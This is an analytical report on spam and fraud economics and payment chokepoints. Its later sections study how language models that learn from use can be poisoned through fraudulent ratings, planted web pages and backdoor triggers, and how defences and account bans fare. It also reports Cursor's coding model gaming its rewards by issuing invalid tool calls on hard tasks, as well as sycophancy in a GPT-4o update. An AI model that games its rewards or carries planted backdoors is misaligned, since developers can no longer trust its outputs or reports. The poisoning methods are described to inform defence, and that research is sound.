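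Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) counts 7.6 billion phishing emails in three months. Among attacks that carried a malicious file or link, 94 to 96% tried to steal passwords and 4 to 6% delivered conventional malware. Microsoft also saw between 3.4 million and 9 million emails a month from people impersonating business contacts. About nine in ten of these opened with a vague question such as "Are you at your desk?" and left the request for money until later.

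The possible points of control differ with what the victim hands over:

| Type of spam | What the victim hands over | Who could stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for pills | A card payment | The shop's acquiring bank, among others |
| Fake sign-in page | A password | Nobody yet, because there is no payment |
| Fake rent notice or payroll request | A bank transfer | The victim's bank or the receiving bank |
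| Blackmail | Bitcoin | Nobody, once the victim has sent it |

Sender authentication does little against some of these messages. On 1 June 2026, one sender reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Some of the emails were written as if from a chief executive who wanted his salary paid into a different account. They came through Amazon's bulk-mail service from a domain with working SPF and DKIM, so they passed both checks.

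Language models now write a large share of spam. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) examines malicious emails that the company had detected. The researchers calibrated three AI-text detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT launched, which people almost certainly wrote. The most precise detector attributed at least 51% of the spam in April 2025 to language models, but only about 14% of the emails impersonating business contacts. Most recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken, so the share may differ elsewhere. Spammers seem to use the models mainly to polish and vary their text. This may help messages get past filters, but it doesn't change how the money reaches the sender.

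### Displacement or elimination

Displacement means attackers carry on with another tool, in another place or in another line of business. Elimination means they stop and nobody replaces them. Researchers who count only the old activity can't tell which of the two happened.

In early March 2026, Microsoft led an action against the infrastructure of Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to other criminals. According to Microsoft, emails linked to the service fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. No other service had replaced it at a comparable scale by then.

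The action can't have caused all of that fall. Microsoft's monthly percentages imply about 8.7 million emails in February, so Tycoon2FA's volume had already fallen by over 40% before the action. From February to June, it fell by 86%.

Meanwhile, fraudulent calls through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. This could be displacement, but the timing mostly doesn't fit. Microsoft reports that the calls increased by about 80% in the first half of 2026, so they were already at five or six times the mid-2025 level in January.

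Eliminating Tycoon2FA entirely would have made little difference to the total, since it sent well under 1% of the phishing emails that Microsoft detects. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. In June 2026, when Tycoon2FA was at its lowest, APWG recorded 425,808 attacks, the most in any month since April 2023.

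### Blackmail paid in bitcoin

In a typical blackmail email, the sender claims to have hacked the reader's computer and recorded compromising video. He threatens to send it to the reader's contacts unless he receives a few hundred dollars in bitcoin at an address in the message. The video doesn't exist. The sender needs a botnet and a list of email addresses, but he doesn't need a website, goods to ship or a bank.

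*Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) analysed 4,340,736 blackmail emails that a filtering company had collected between October 2018 and February 2019 from computers it knew to be part of botnets. The company had blocked every email, so none of the intended recipients could have paid. But the blackmailers reused bitcoin addresses across many messages, and other people had paid into some of those addresses. Every bitcoin payment appears in a public ledger, so the researchers could look up what each address had received.

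The emails contained 12,533 bitcoin addresses, of which only 245 had received anything. To find more addresses belonging to the same people, the researchers used the standard rule that if one transaction spends from two addresses, the same person probably controls both, because spending from an address requires its secret key. They excluded transactions in which several users pool their payments, since the rule fails there. They also discarded two very large groups of addresses, one of which belonged to the exchange Luno, but kept the few blackmail addresses in them. This left 485 addresses.

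Some payments to these addresses did not come from victims, so the researchers removed transfers between the blackmailers' own addresses and any sum well outside the range that the emails demanded. A stricter version also removed payments that looked like someone emptying one wallet into another. This left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments, worth $1.30 to $1.35 million, from June 2018 to April 2019. The total is a lower bound because it includes only addresses that the researchers could link to one company's blocked mail.

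One person or group probably controlled most of the money. The emails belonged to 35 campaigns with different stories, but shared bitcoin addresses linked groups of messages that made up 99.4% of the emails. The linked addresses received 88.3% of the revenue. But Paquet-Clouston and colleagues suggest that a rented botnet may have come with a tool for collecting bitcoin, so many spammers could have used the same financial system.

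The operators were not especially sophisticated. They demanded an average of $745 in English and $249 in Spanish, but they reused payment addresses across languages and campaigns, so they couldn't easily tell which approach worked. Many emails quoted one of the recipient's real passwords as proof of the claimed hack. The researchers found about half of a sample of these passwords in old public data leaks.

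Blackmail can be profitable at response rates that would lose a pill spammer money. The average blackmail payment was about $577, and the blackmailer doesn't share it with an affiliate programme. Storm's average pill order was $97.57, of which a spammer on 40% commission would receive $39. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite $100 per million messages as one of the prices for renting a botnet. At that price, a pill spammer needs one sale per 390,000 messages to cover the rent, while a blackmailer needs one payment per 5.8 million.

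The researchers estimated a profit of about $1.2 million by assuming that the blackmailers sent 100 million messages a month. The real number is unknown, but at the same rental price, their income would have paid for over 13 billion messages across the 11 months.

Spammers who can no longer sell pills could therefore turn to blackmail, but there is only weak evidence that they did. These blackmail campaigns began about seven years after Visa tightened its rules, and nothing in the data links them to former pharmacy spammers. They also bring in much less money, around $1.5 million a year. GlavMed and SpamIt sold $67.7 million worth of goods in 2009, which at their average commission would have paid their advertisers about $24 million. Unless the researchers missed most of the payments, blackmail replaced only a small part of that income.

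### Where a chokepoint can reappear

Banks can refuse or reverse a card payment, but a bitcoin payment needs only the payer's valid signature, and no company has to approve the recipient. The recipient can create new addresses for free, so there is no merchant account to close and no deposit to forfeit. If the victim of an extortion email realises the next day that the threat was empty, no bank can return the money.

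Paquet-Clouston and colleagues concluded that defenders should concentrate on filtering, for example by flagging emails that come from a botnet and contain a bitcoin address. Blackmailers have adapted to such filters. Kaspersky reports that they used to disguise the address with stray characters and other clutter, but began putting it in a QR code instead in 2025.

It may still be possible to block the money when the criminal tries to spend it. To turn bitcoin into dollars or euros, he will usually need an exchange, and these companies can ask customers who they are and freeze their accounts. The blackmailers held each payment for an average of five and a half days before moving it, so an exchange would have had some time to act if someone had warned it.

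However, the researchers could trace only 3.8 of about 282 bitcoins in revenue to known exchanges. That is 1.4%, though the paper prints 0.135%, apparently because of a calculation error. Another 17% passed through wallets older than the campaigns, which may have belonged to exchanges or money launderers. The researchers identified wallet owners from public labels, so the true share that reached exchanges could be much higher.

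Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They are easier to control than bitcoin because the company that issues them may be able to freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Tether's stablecoin, USDT, is the standard currency of the guarantee marketplaces, where many online fraudsters buy their supplies.

### Three marketplaces in sixteen months

A guarantee marketplace is a network of mostly Chinese-language chat groups on the messaging app Telegram. Its merchants sell stolen data, scam websites and money laundering services. The marketplace holds a deposit from each merchant and uses it to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson of the blockchain-tracing company Elliptic, describes what happened to the three largest marketplaces.

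| Marketplace | Value handled | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | At least $31 billion | Telegram ban, May 2025 | Merchants moved to Tudou |
| Tudou Guarantee | $14.6 billion | Closure after Chinese police pressure, early 2026 | Xinbi took the lead |
| Xinbi Guarantee | At least $24 billion | Telegram ban, May 2025; American sanctions and seizures, September 2026 | New channels after the ban; main channel offline after the seizures |

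The Huione ban is the best measured. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that Elliptic found payments into Huione fell almost to zero after 13 May 2025. By late June, payments into Tudou had reached Huione's old level. Huione had prepared for the ban. According to Lawfare, it had bought 30% of Tudou and launched its own stablecoin, which it claimed nobody could freeze.

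Huione's payment company, Huione Pay, gained business after Telegram's ban because Tudou's merchants also kept their money there. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* found that Huione Pay's transaction volume rose by 50% after the ban, then settled about 10% above its earlier level. Telegram had removed the place where merchants met their customers, but they could still pay each other. Disconnecting McColo had a similar weakness, since SpamIt kept paying commissions.

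Telegram banned Xinbi's channels in the same month, but Xinbi opened new ones, and TRM Labs saw Xinbi's daily inflows rise by 90%. In January 2026, Robinson said in The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) that about as many of these markets were operating as before. Telegram had by then stopped acting against them, arguing that Chinese users needed a way around their government's limits on moving money abroad. Robinson replied that Xinbi was almost entirely devoted to scams.

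Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that in September 2026 the US government imposed sanctions, seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets and obtained a court warrant for Xinbi's Telegram channels. Xinbi had been handling $35 million a day, so the seizure amounted to about a day and a half of its turnover. The seizure may have hurt the owners more than that comparison suggests, because most of the turnover was other people's money.

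Individual merchants can move easily. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles Tajin Group, a merchant that sells phishing services, stolen card data and money laundering. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) reports that the group spent a year on a smaller marketplace, Dabai, before moving to Xinbi around May 2026. The group had also traded in anonymous phone numbers and at least 100 Telegram usernames.

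Robinson therefore wants governments to make Telegram close all such marketplaces and make Tether freeze the wallets they use. Elliptic sells the kind of tracing this would require, but the argument is sound within limits, because dozens of marketplaces can replace Xinbi and all of them depend on Telegram and Tether. The effect of a freeze would depend on whether merchants could persuade their customers to accept a different currency.

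### When attack sellers lost PayPal

Customers who buy by choice may not follow a seller to a new payment method. The best evidence comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributed their success partly to accepting PayPal.

Karami, Park and McCoy studied these services and worked with PayPal to disrupt them. They posed as customers to find out which PayPal accounts the services used, and PayPal then restricted those accounts and froze the money in them. Noobpreneur's *It's All About The Money* (2015) reports that the share of active services fell from 70–80% to a low of 10% within days. "Active" probably means able to take PayPal payments, since some services stayed open and switched to bitcoin.

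Revenue is a better measure of the damage. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy used a leaked database from vDOS that covers the time before and after PayPal's action. vDOS was a large booter that launched 915,000 attacks and earned over $597,000 in two years, or about 65 cents per attack. The main result, as quoted by PYMNTS, is that monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before the intervention and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month.

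vDOS lost about half its income. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, examines how its customers responded to the loss of PayPal, using data up to July 2016. vDOS closed only after someone hacked it and police arrested the people running it.

A before-and-after comparison of one service can't prove that PayPal caused the whole decline, and it may understate the effect on the trade, because vDOS could have picked up customers from competitors that closed. The loss was smaller than the 90% Savage reported for shops that could no longer take cards, perhaps because people who buy attacks online are more willing to learn to use bitcoin than people who buy pills.

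The booter trade survived PayPal's intervention, and police seized another 49 booter domains more than seven years later, in December 2022. PayPal had made the service less convenient to pay for. That inconvenience matters a great deal to someone spending a few dollars on an attack, but much less to a blackmail victim who believes the threat or a professional fraudster who already keeps his money in USDT.

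### Cutting off lawful sellers

Payment companies can put the same pressure on sellers who have broken no law. In July 2025, Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Steam's new rules required developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. The smaller shop Itch.io also removed adult games from sale or hid them from search, and it too blamed payment processors.

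Mastercard denied responsibility for the removal of NSFW games, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites. Its statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, included the line "we allow all lawful purchases on our network", but Mastercard also said that merchants must have controls to prevent unlawful purchases, including sales of illegal adult content. PC Gamer pointed out that the games were legal in the United States, though some might break the law in other countries.

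Valve, which owns Steam, gave a different account. According to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), Valve asked to speak to Mastercard directly, without success. Mastercard instead spoke to the payment processors and their acquiring banks. Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell games that were legal to distribute. The processors rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7.

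Spilled's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions* explains that the rule forbids illegal sales and also any transaction that Mastercard, at its discretion, decides may damage its reputation or reflect badly on its brand. A lawful sale can therefore break the rule, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to allow all lawful purchases.

Both companies' accounts of who did what could still be true. A vague Mastercard rule could have worried the banks, which answer to Mastercard for their merchants, without Mastercard reviewing any games. A cautious bank or processor will then forbid more than Mastercard itself might have. The seller has to argue with an intermediary that didn't write the rule and takes a risk by interpreting it generously.

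Valve had no specific complaint to answer and no judge to hear its side. The trademark complaints of 2011 were narrower, because each concerned a particular shop's use of the owner's brand and the bank could dispute the complaint. In the Xinbi case, the American government needed a judge's approval to seize the Telegram channels.

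## How far robust learning can protect a language model that keeps learning

Gmail's filter learns partly from the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons, which spammers with Gmail accounts can press too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked.

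This is poisoning, feeding a learning system data chosen to change its behaviour in the attacker's favour. Language models that learn from their users face the same problem. One possible defence is robust learning, a family of training methods meant to work well even when some of the data is malicious.

For filters, Bursztein recommended the simpler approach of limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's later reports less weight. An attacker then needs more accounts rather than more clicks. Bursztein also noted that limits on what one account can do had helped create a busy black market in accounts.

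### How a deployed model learns from use

A learning language model is one whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) or stored memory change through use after release. It can learn from several kinds of data, and an attacker needs something different to corrupt each kind.

| Source of learning | What changes | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers | Weights | Accounts that can rate |
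| Conversations and other user behaviour | Weights | Accounts that use the product |
| Feedback saved as notes | Stored memory | A way to get false feedback saved |
| New web pages | Weights | Pages that the developer will collect |

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the "Love" reactions that people gave the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The developers used these reactions to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then trained the chatbot to score well on it. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The developers did no major filtering of the reaction data and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing biases. Only about 0.1% of replies received a reaction, so an account that gave every reply a "Love" would supply as many reactions as about 1,000 typical users who each sent the same number of messages.

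Ratings can cause trouble even if all users rate honestly. OpenAI reported that its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause this. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), together they weakened the main reward signal.

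Cursor, which makes a code editor, has documented a much faster process for its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software turns their responses into rewards.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions and adjusts all the model's weights.
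3. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

In a comparison on live users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

The training also rewarded unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures. Discarding suspicious data is also an obvious defence against poisoning, but this case shows that the rule for discarding data can itself be exploited.

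Jackson and colleagues discuss the model gaming its rewards, but not malicious users. In principle, someone with many accounts could keep insecure code and complain about secure code. A few accounts would probably have little effect on Composer's general behaviour, because the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

Agents can also learn without changing their weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that store lessons from feedback after each task. The feedback can be a single bit showing whether the agent left a database in the correct state. In the experiment this bit came from the known right answer, but in real use it might come from a customer, who could lie. A developer can at least delete a false lesson from the agent's stored notes, which is much easier than removing one from a model's weights.

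### Averages and medians

The basic idea of robust learning is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose users rate an answer and a share ε (epsilon) of the ratings is malicious. If the honest ratings average *μ* and the malicious ones average *z*, the overall average is

(1 − ε) × *μ* + ε × *z*

If the ratings have no upper limit, the attacker can move the average as far as he likes with a single malicious rating by choosing a huge *z*. If they run from 0 to 1, as with thumbs down and thumbs up, he can move it by at most ε.

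The median, the middle rating in sorted order, is much harder to move. If the attacker gives only extremely high ratings, they all go to the top of the list, and making them even higher doesn't change the median. The median is then higher than a fraction 1 / (2 × (1 − ε)) of the honest ratings. With ε at 10%, this puts it at the 56th percentile of the honest ratings instead of the 50th, and with ε at 40%, at the 83rd. Once ε reaches one half, the attacker can put the median wherever he wants.

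These percentiles give a standard error bound. If the honest ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the attacker can move the median by at most

*σ* × Φ⁻¹(1 / (2 × (1 − ε)))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a number of standard deviations from the middle. For small ε, this is roughly 1.25 × ε × *σ*. The limit is 0.14*σ* when ε is 10% and 0.97*σ* when ε is 40%. There is also some random error, which shrinks as more people rate. The attacker's part shrinks only if ε does.

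A better algorithm can't remove this dependence on ε. Suppose 2% of raters report that a medical answer contains a dangerous mistake. They could be attackers or the only doctors among the raters, and the ratings would be identical in both cases.

Training a language model involves billions of numbers instead of one, but the same idea applies. Each training example pulls the weights in some direction, and ordinary training averages the pulls. A robust method limits the influence of examples that pull unusually hard or in an unusual direction. Such a method may also suppress rare but correct information, for the same reason it might ignore the doctors.

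### The price of an account

The bound is useful only if ε is small, and the algorithm cannot control ε. Suppose 10,000 honest people each rate an answer once, and an attacker has $5,000 to spend on accounts that can each rate it once. The prices below are invented.

| Price of an account | Malicious accounts | Malicious share of ratings (ε) | Where the median falls among honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
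| $0.05 | 100,000 | 91% | Wherever the attacker wants |
| $0.50 | 10,000 | 50% | Wherever the attacker wants |
| $1 | 5,000 | 33% | 75th percentile |
| $5 | 1,000 | 9% | 55th percentile |
| $20 | 250 | 2.4% | 51st percentile |

If an attacker has a budget *B*, each account has a price *p* and there are *H* honest raters, the attacker's share of the ratings is ε = *B* / (*B* + *p* × *H*). That share is half when the price is *B* / *H*, here 50 cents. The algorithm is the same in every row, but it gives no protection at 5 cents and almost complete protection at $20. A developer who relies on the median therefore also relies on whatever keeps accounts expensive, such as identity checks and bans.

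The number of honest raters matters as much as the price of an account, and a single subject can have far fewer of them than the whole product. If only 100 of the 10,000 users ever rate answers about a rare disease, the attacker's 250 accounts, at $20 each, would supply 71% of the ratings on that subject. The median would fail there even though he holds only 2.4% of all accounts.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

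An attacker may not need a large share of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant one, however much clean text the model was trained on (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

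The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models normally train on more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

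The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200.

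The pattern also held for other behaviours and a later stage of training. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

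The error bound for the median doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the data as a whole. The attacker wrote a tiny fraction of the training text but all of the documents that contain the trigger, so ε is 100% for that phrase. Clean text about other things doesn't teach the model what should follow the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't counteract the attacker's documents.

The experiment has several limits as evidence about real systems:

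- The models were much smaller than today's leading ones.
- Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours. More complicated ones, such as making an agent act maliciously in a specific situation, may need more examples.
- Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. Earlier results on this were inconclusive.
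- The attacker's documents have to get into the training data. The paper cites an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset, which would be far more than enough.

The number 250 also shouldn't be assumed to apply to all kinds of poisoning, because some examples do much more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data produced up to 60% misaligned answers, while a different 5% produced only 20%.

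### Teaching a model falsehoods with the thumbs-up button

Users can teach a model false statements through ratings, which look safer than web pages because a user who rates an answer can't write the training text himself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs up when it produced the false statement and a thumbs down when it produced the true one. The next round of training made the false statement more likely, even in response to ordinary questions.

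The researchers tried this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In one test they taught it that an invented animal called a "wag" was real. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the simulated attacker. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check before release would probably have missed the attack.

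Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for documents. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training with 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones.

That test has as many ordinary ratings as the account-price example has honest raters. If each account can rate only once, 100 malicious ratings cost $2,000 at $20 an account, well within the attacker's $5,000. Those ratings are only 1% of the total, which would hardly move a median. An account would have to cost more than $50 to put 100 of them beyond his budget. If the developer doesn't limit the number of ratings per user, the attacker may need only one account.

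The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, and false claims about invented animals and financial news appeared only after very many malicious ratings. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach. With 200 malicious ratings out of 2,000, 60% of the model's programs skipped a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

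The results may also depend on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers. This is clearly much smaller than the effect with KTO, though they describe the two as comparable.

The ordinary ratings came from a public dataset rather than live users, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. The researchers did not train GPT-5, and used it only to check that a stronger model would follow the instruction to choose at random. The study shows that ratings can train false facts and bad habits into a model's weights, but it doesn't show how many ratings an attack on a large commercial model would take.

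### What defences in training can do

Some of the defences Bursztein recommended for filters also suit language models. A developer can run the old and new versions on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and refuse to release a version that fails on a fixed "golden" set of examples. Cursor's tests before each release serve a similar purpose. These checks should catch an attack that makes the model worse in general, but they reveal a backdoor only if the tests happen to include its trigger.

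The checks also need to be independent of the data under attack. OpenAI tested promising updates on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If an attacker's accounts supply ratings for both the training and the test, the change he wanted may pass.

Developers can also screen training data before using it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data, so checking each dataset separately isn't enough.

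Looking for suspicious contributors has a similar weakness. In federated training, each participant trains a small add-on to the model with its own data, and a central server combines the add-ons. A robust method can discount a few participants whose contributions look very different from the rest. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) finds that existing defences fail when poisoned data is spread thinly among honest participants. Each participant has only a little of it, so none stands out.

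A more direct method works backwards from the model's behaviour to the examples that caused it. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) uses a statistical estimate of each example's effect to find poisoned data without knowing the attack in advance. Such estimates have traditionally required too much computation for large models, which is a problem for a company that wants to release a new version every five hours. If they come to require little enough, the defender could prevent much of the harm by removing a small part of the data, because some bad examples do more harm than others.

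The most encouraging results concern repairing a model after it has been damaged. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. A developer could have trusted people write a dataset that small. However, the misalignment in the experiment showed up in ordinary use, and the same treatment might not remove a backdoor.

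Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their language-switching backdoor, but only slowly, over at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor is gone. If the model keeps learning from the same users, the attacker can also keep adding poison while the developer tries to remove the backdoor.

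## Controls outside the model: accounts, sources and money

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the weak point of the spam business by asking how many suppliers each part had and how much it cost to replace one. An attack on a language model that keeps learning has up to five steps, and the same questions apply to each.

| Step | Suppliers | Replacing one |
|---|---|---|
| Getting accounts | A few AI companies, but many resellers | Cheap and quick |
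| Publishing content | Countless websites, domains and comment sections | About $1 for a domain, nothing for a comment |
| Having a crawler collect it | The public archive Common Crawl and the developers' own crawlers | Hard |
| Having the model learn it | One, the model's developer | Impossible without choosing another target |
| Profiting | Card networks and banks, if the attacker sells something | Expensive for a shop; irrelevant to a state |

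Few attackers need all five steps. Someone who misuses the thumbs-up button needs accounts but no website. A propagandist who puts up websites for crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) can do without accounts.

Collecting and learning look like the best chokepoints. The evidence on accounts and publishing mostly shows how easily attackers replace what they lose.

### Accounts and bans

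The best evidence on mass account abuse concerns distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that does this wants to copy the stronger model rather than corrupt it, but it needs many accounts that seem unconnected, as does an attacker trying to cast many false votes.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

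The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described the same trade seven months later in a joint advisory on Chinese companies copying American models. By then, the companies had software that switched to another route as soon as a provider blocked one. The resellers charged a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the bans had not made access scarce.

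The bans did not stop Moonshot either. The agencies report that it trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after its February disclosure. The bans may still have slowed the companies down, but neither publication estimates by how much. Lawfare also doubted that a White House plan against distillation would worry China's AI labs.

The agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. This might catch a distiller, whose accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each in Anthropic's case. It probably wouldn't catch someone who spreads 100 malicious ratings over 100 accounts, and 100 ratings were enough in one experiment by Hillel and colleagues.

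Payment details are more useful against a small attack. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts to each other partly because they shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Card records can therefore help identify an attacker even if he never receives a card payment. He can avoid being identified this way by buying accounts from a reseller that uses many different cards.

The timing of a ban also matters more for poisoning than for distillation. A ban stops a distiller from collecting more answers with that account, but if a poisoner's account is banned after it has voted, its earlier votes still count unless the developer deletes them before the next round of training.

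### What two influence campaigns lost

In October 2026, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the rule evidently didn't keep the Russian group out.

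The Russian group ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local employees seem to have believed it was real, and they wrote much of what it published. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and also for some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. The ban therefore took away their help with reports and forgeries, but not the organisation or its staff.

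The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered their articles to news sites. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The group had used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and the pitches to editors. Banning the group's accounts did not remove the articles, so a crawler could still collect them.

Planted articles like these are probably a better way to reach a model than fake accounts on social media. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people. Such outlets are also less likely to be on a developer's blocklist. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, quoted by LAist, argued in 2024 that AI helps propagandists produce and translate more text, but that their main problem is distributing it in a way that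 seems credible.

Banned groups also come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that the company exposed in October 2024 and had to ban again a year later. By then, the group was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. A ban by one company works best if the others learn of it, so both Anthropic and the US agencies want AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts.

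OpenAI's monitoring also let it see what the Russian operators claimed to have achieved, because their reports to their superior passed through ChatGPT. OpenAI could check those claims against what had appeared online and give its findings to the authorities.

### Publishing: seized domains and planted comments

Governments can seize the domains of propaganda sites. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains used by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitates news sites. Replacing them all would have cost at most $32 at the 2010 bulk price of up to $1 per domain.

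A seizure may set back an attack on language models more than that price suggests, because crawlers can take a long time to find a new site. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl's copies of the English-language site of Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. The site had been growing since 2023, but in November 2024 the archive held 37 of its articles. A year later, it held about 40,000. If crawlers took as long to find a replacement domain, the network could lose a year of exposure to them after a seizure. The seizure would not delete the 40,000 copies, which developers could still use for training.

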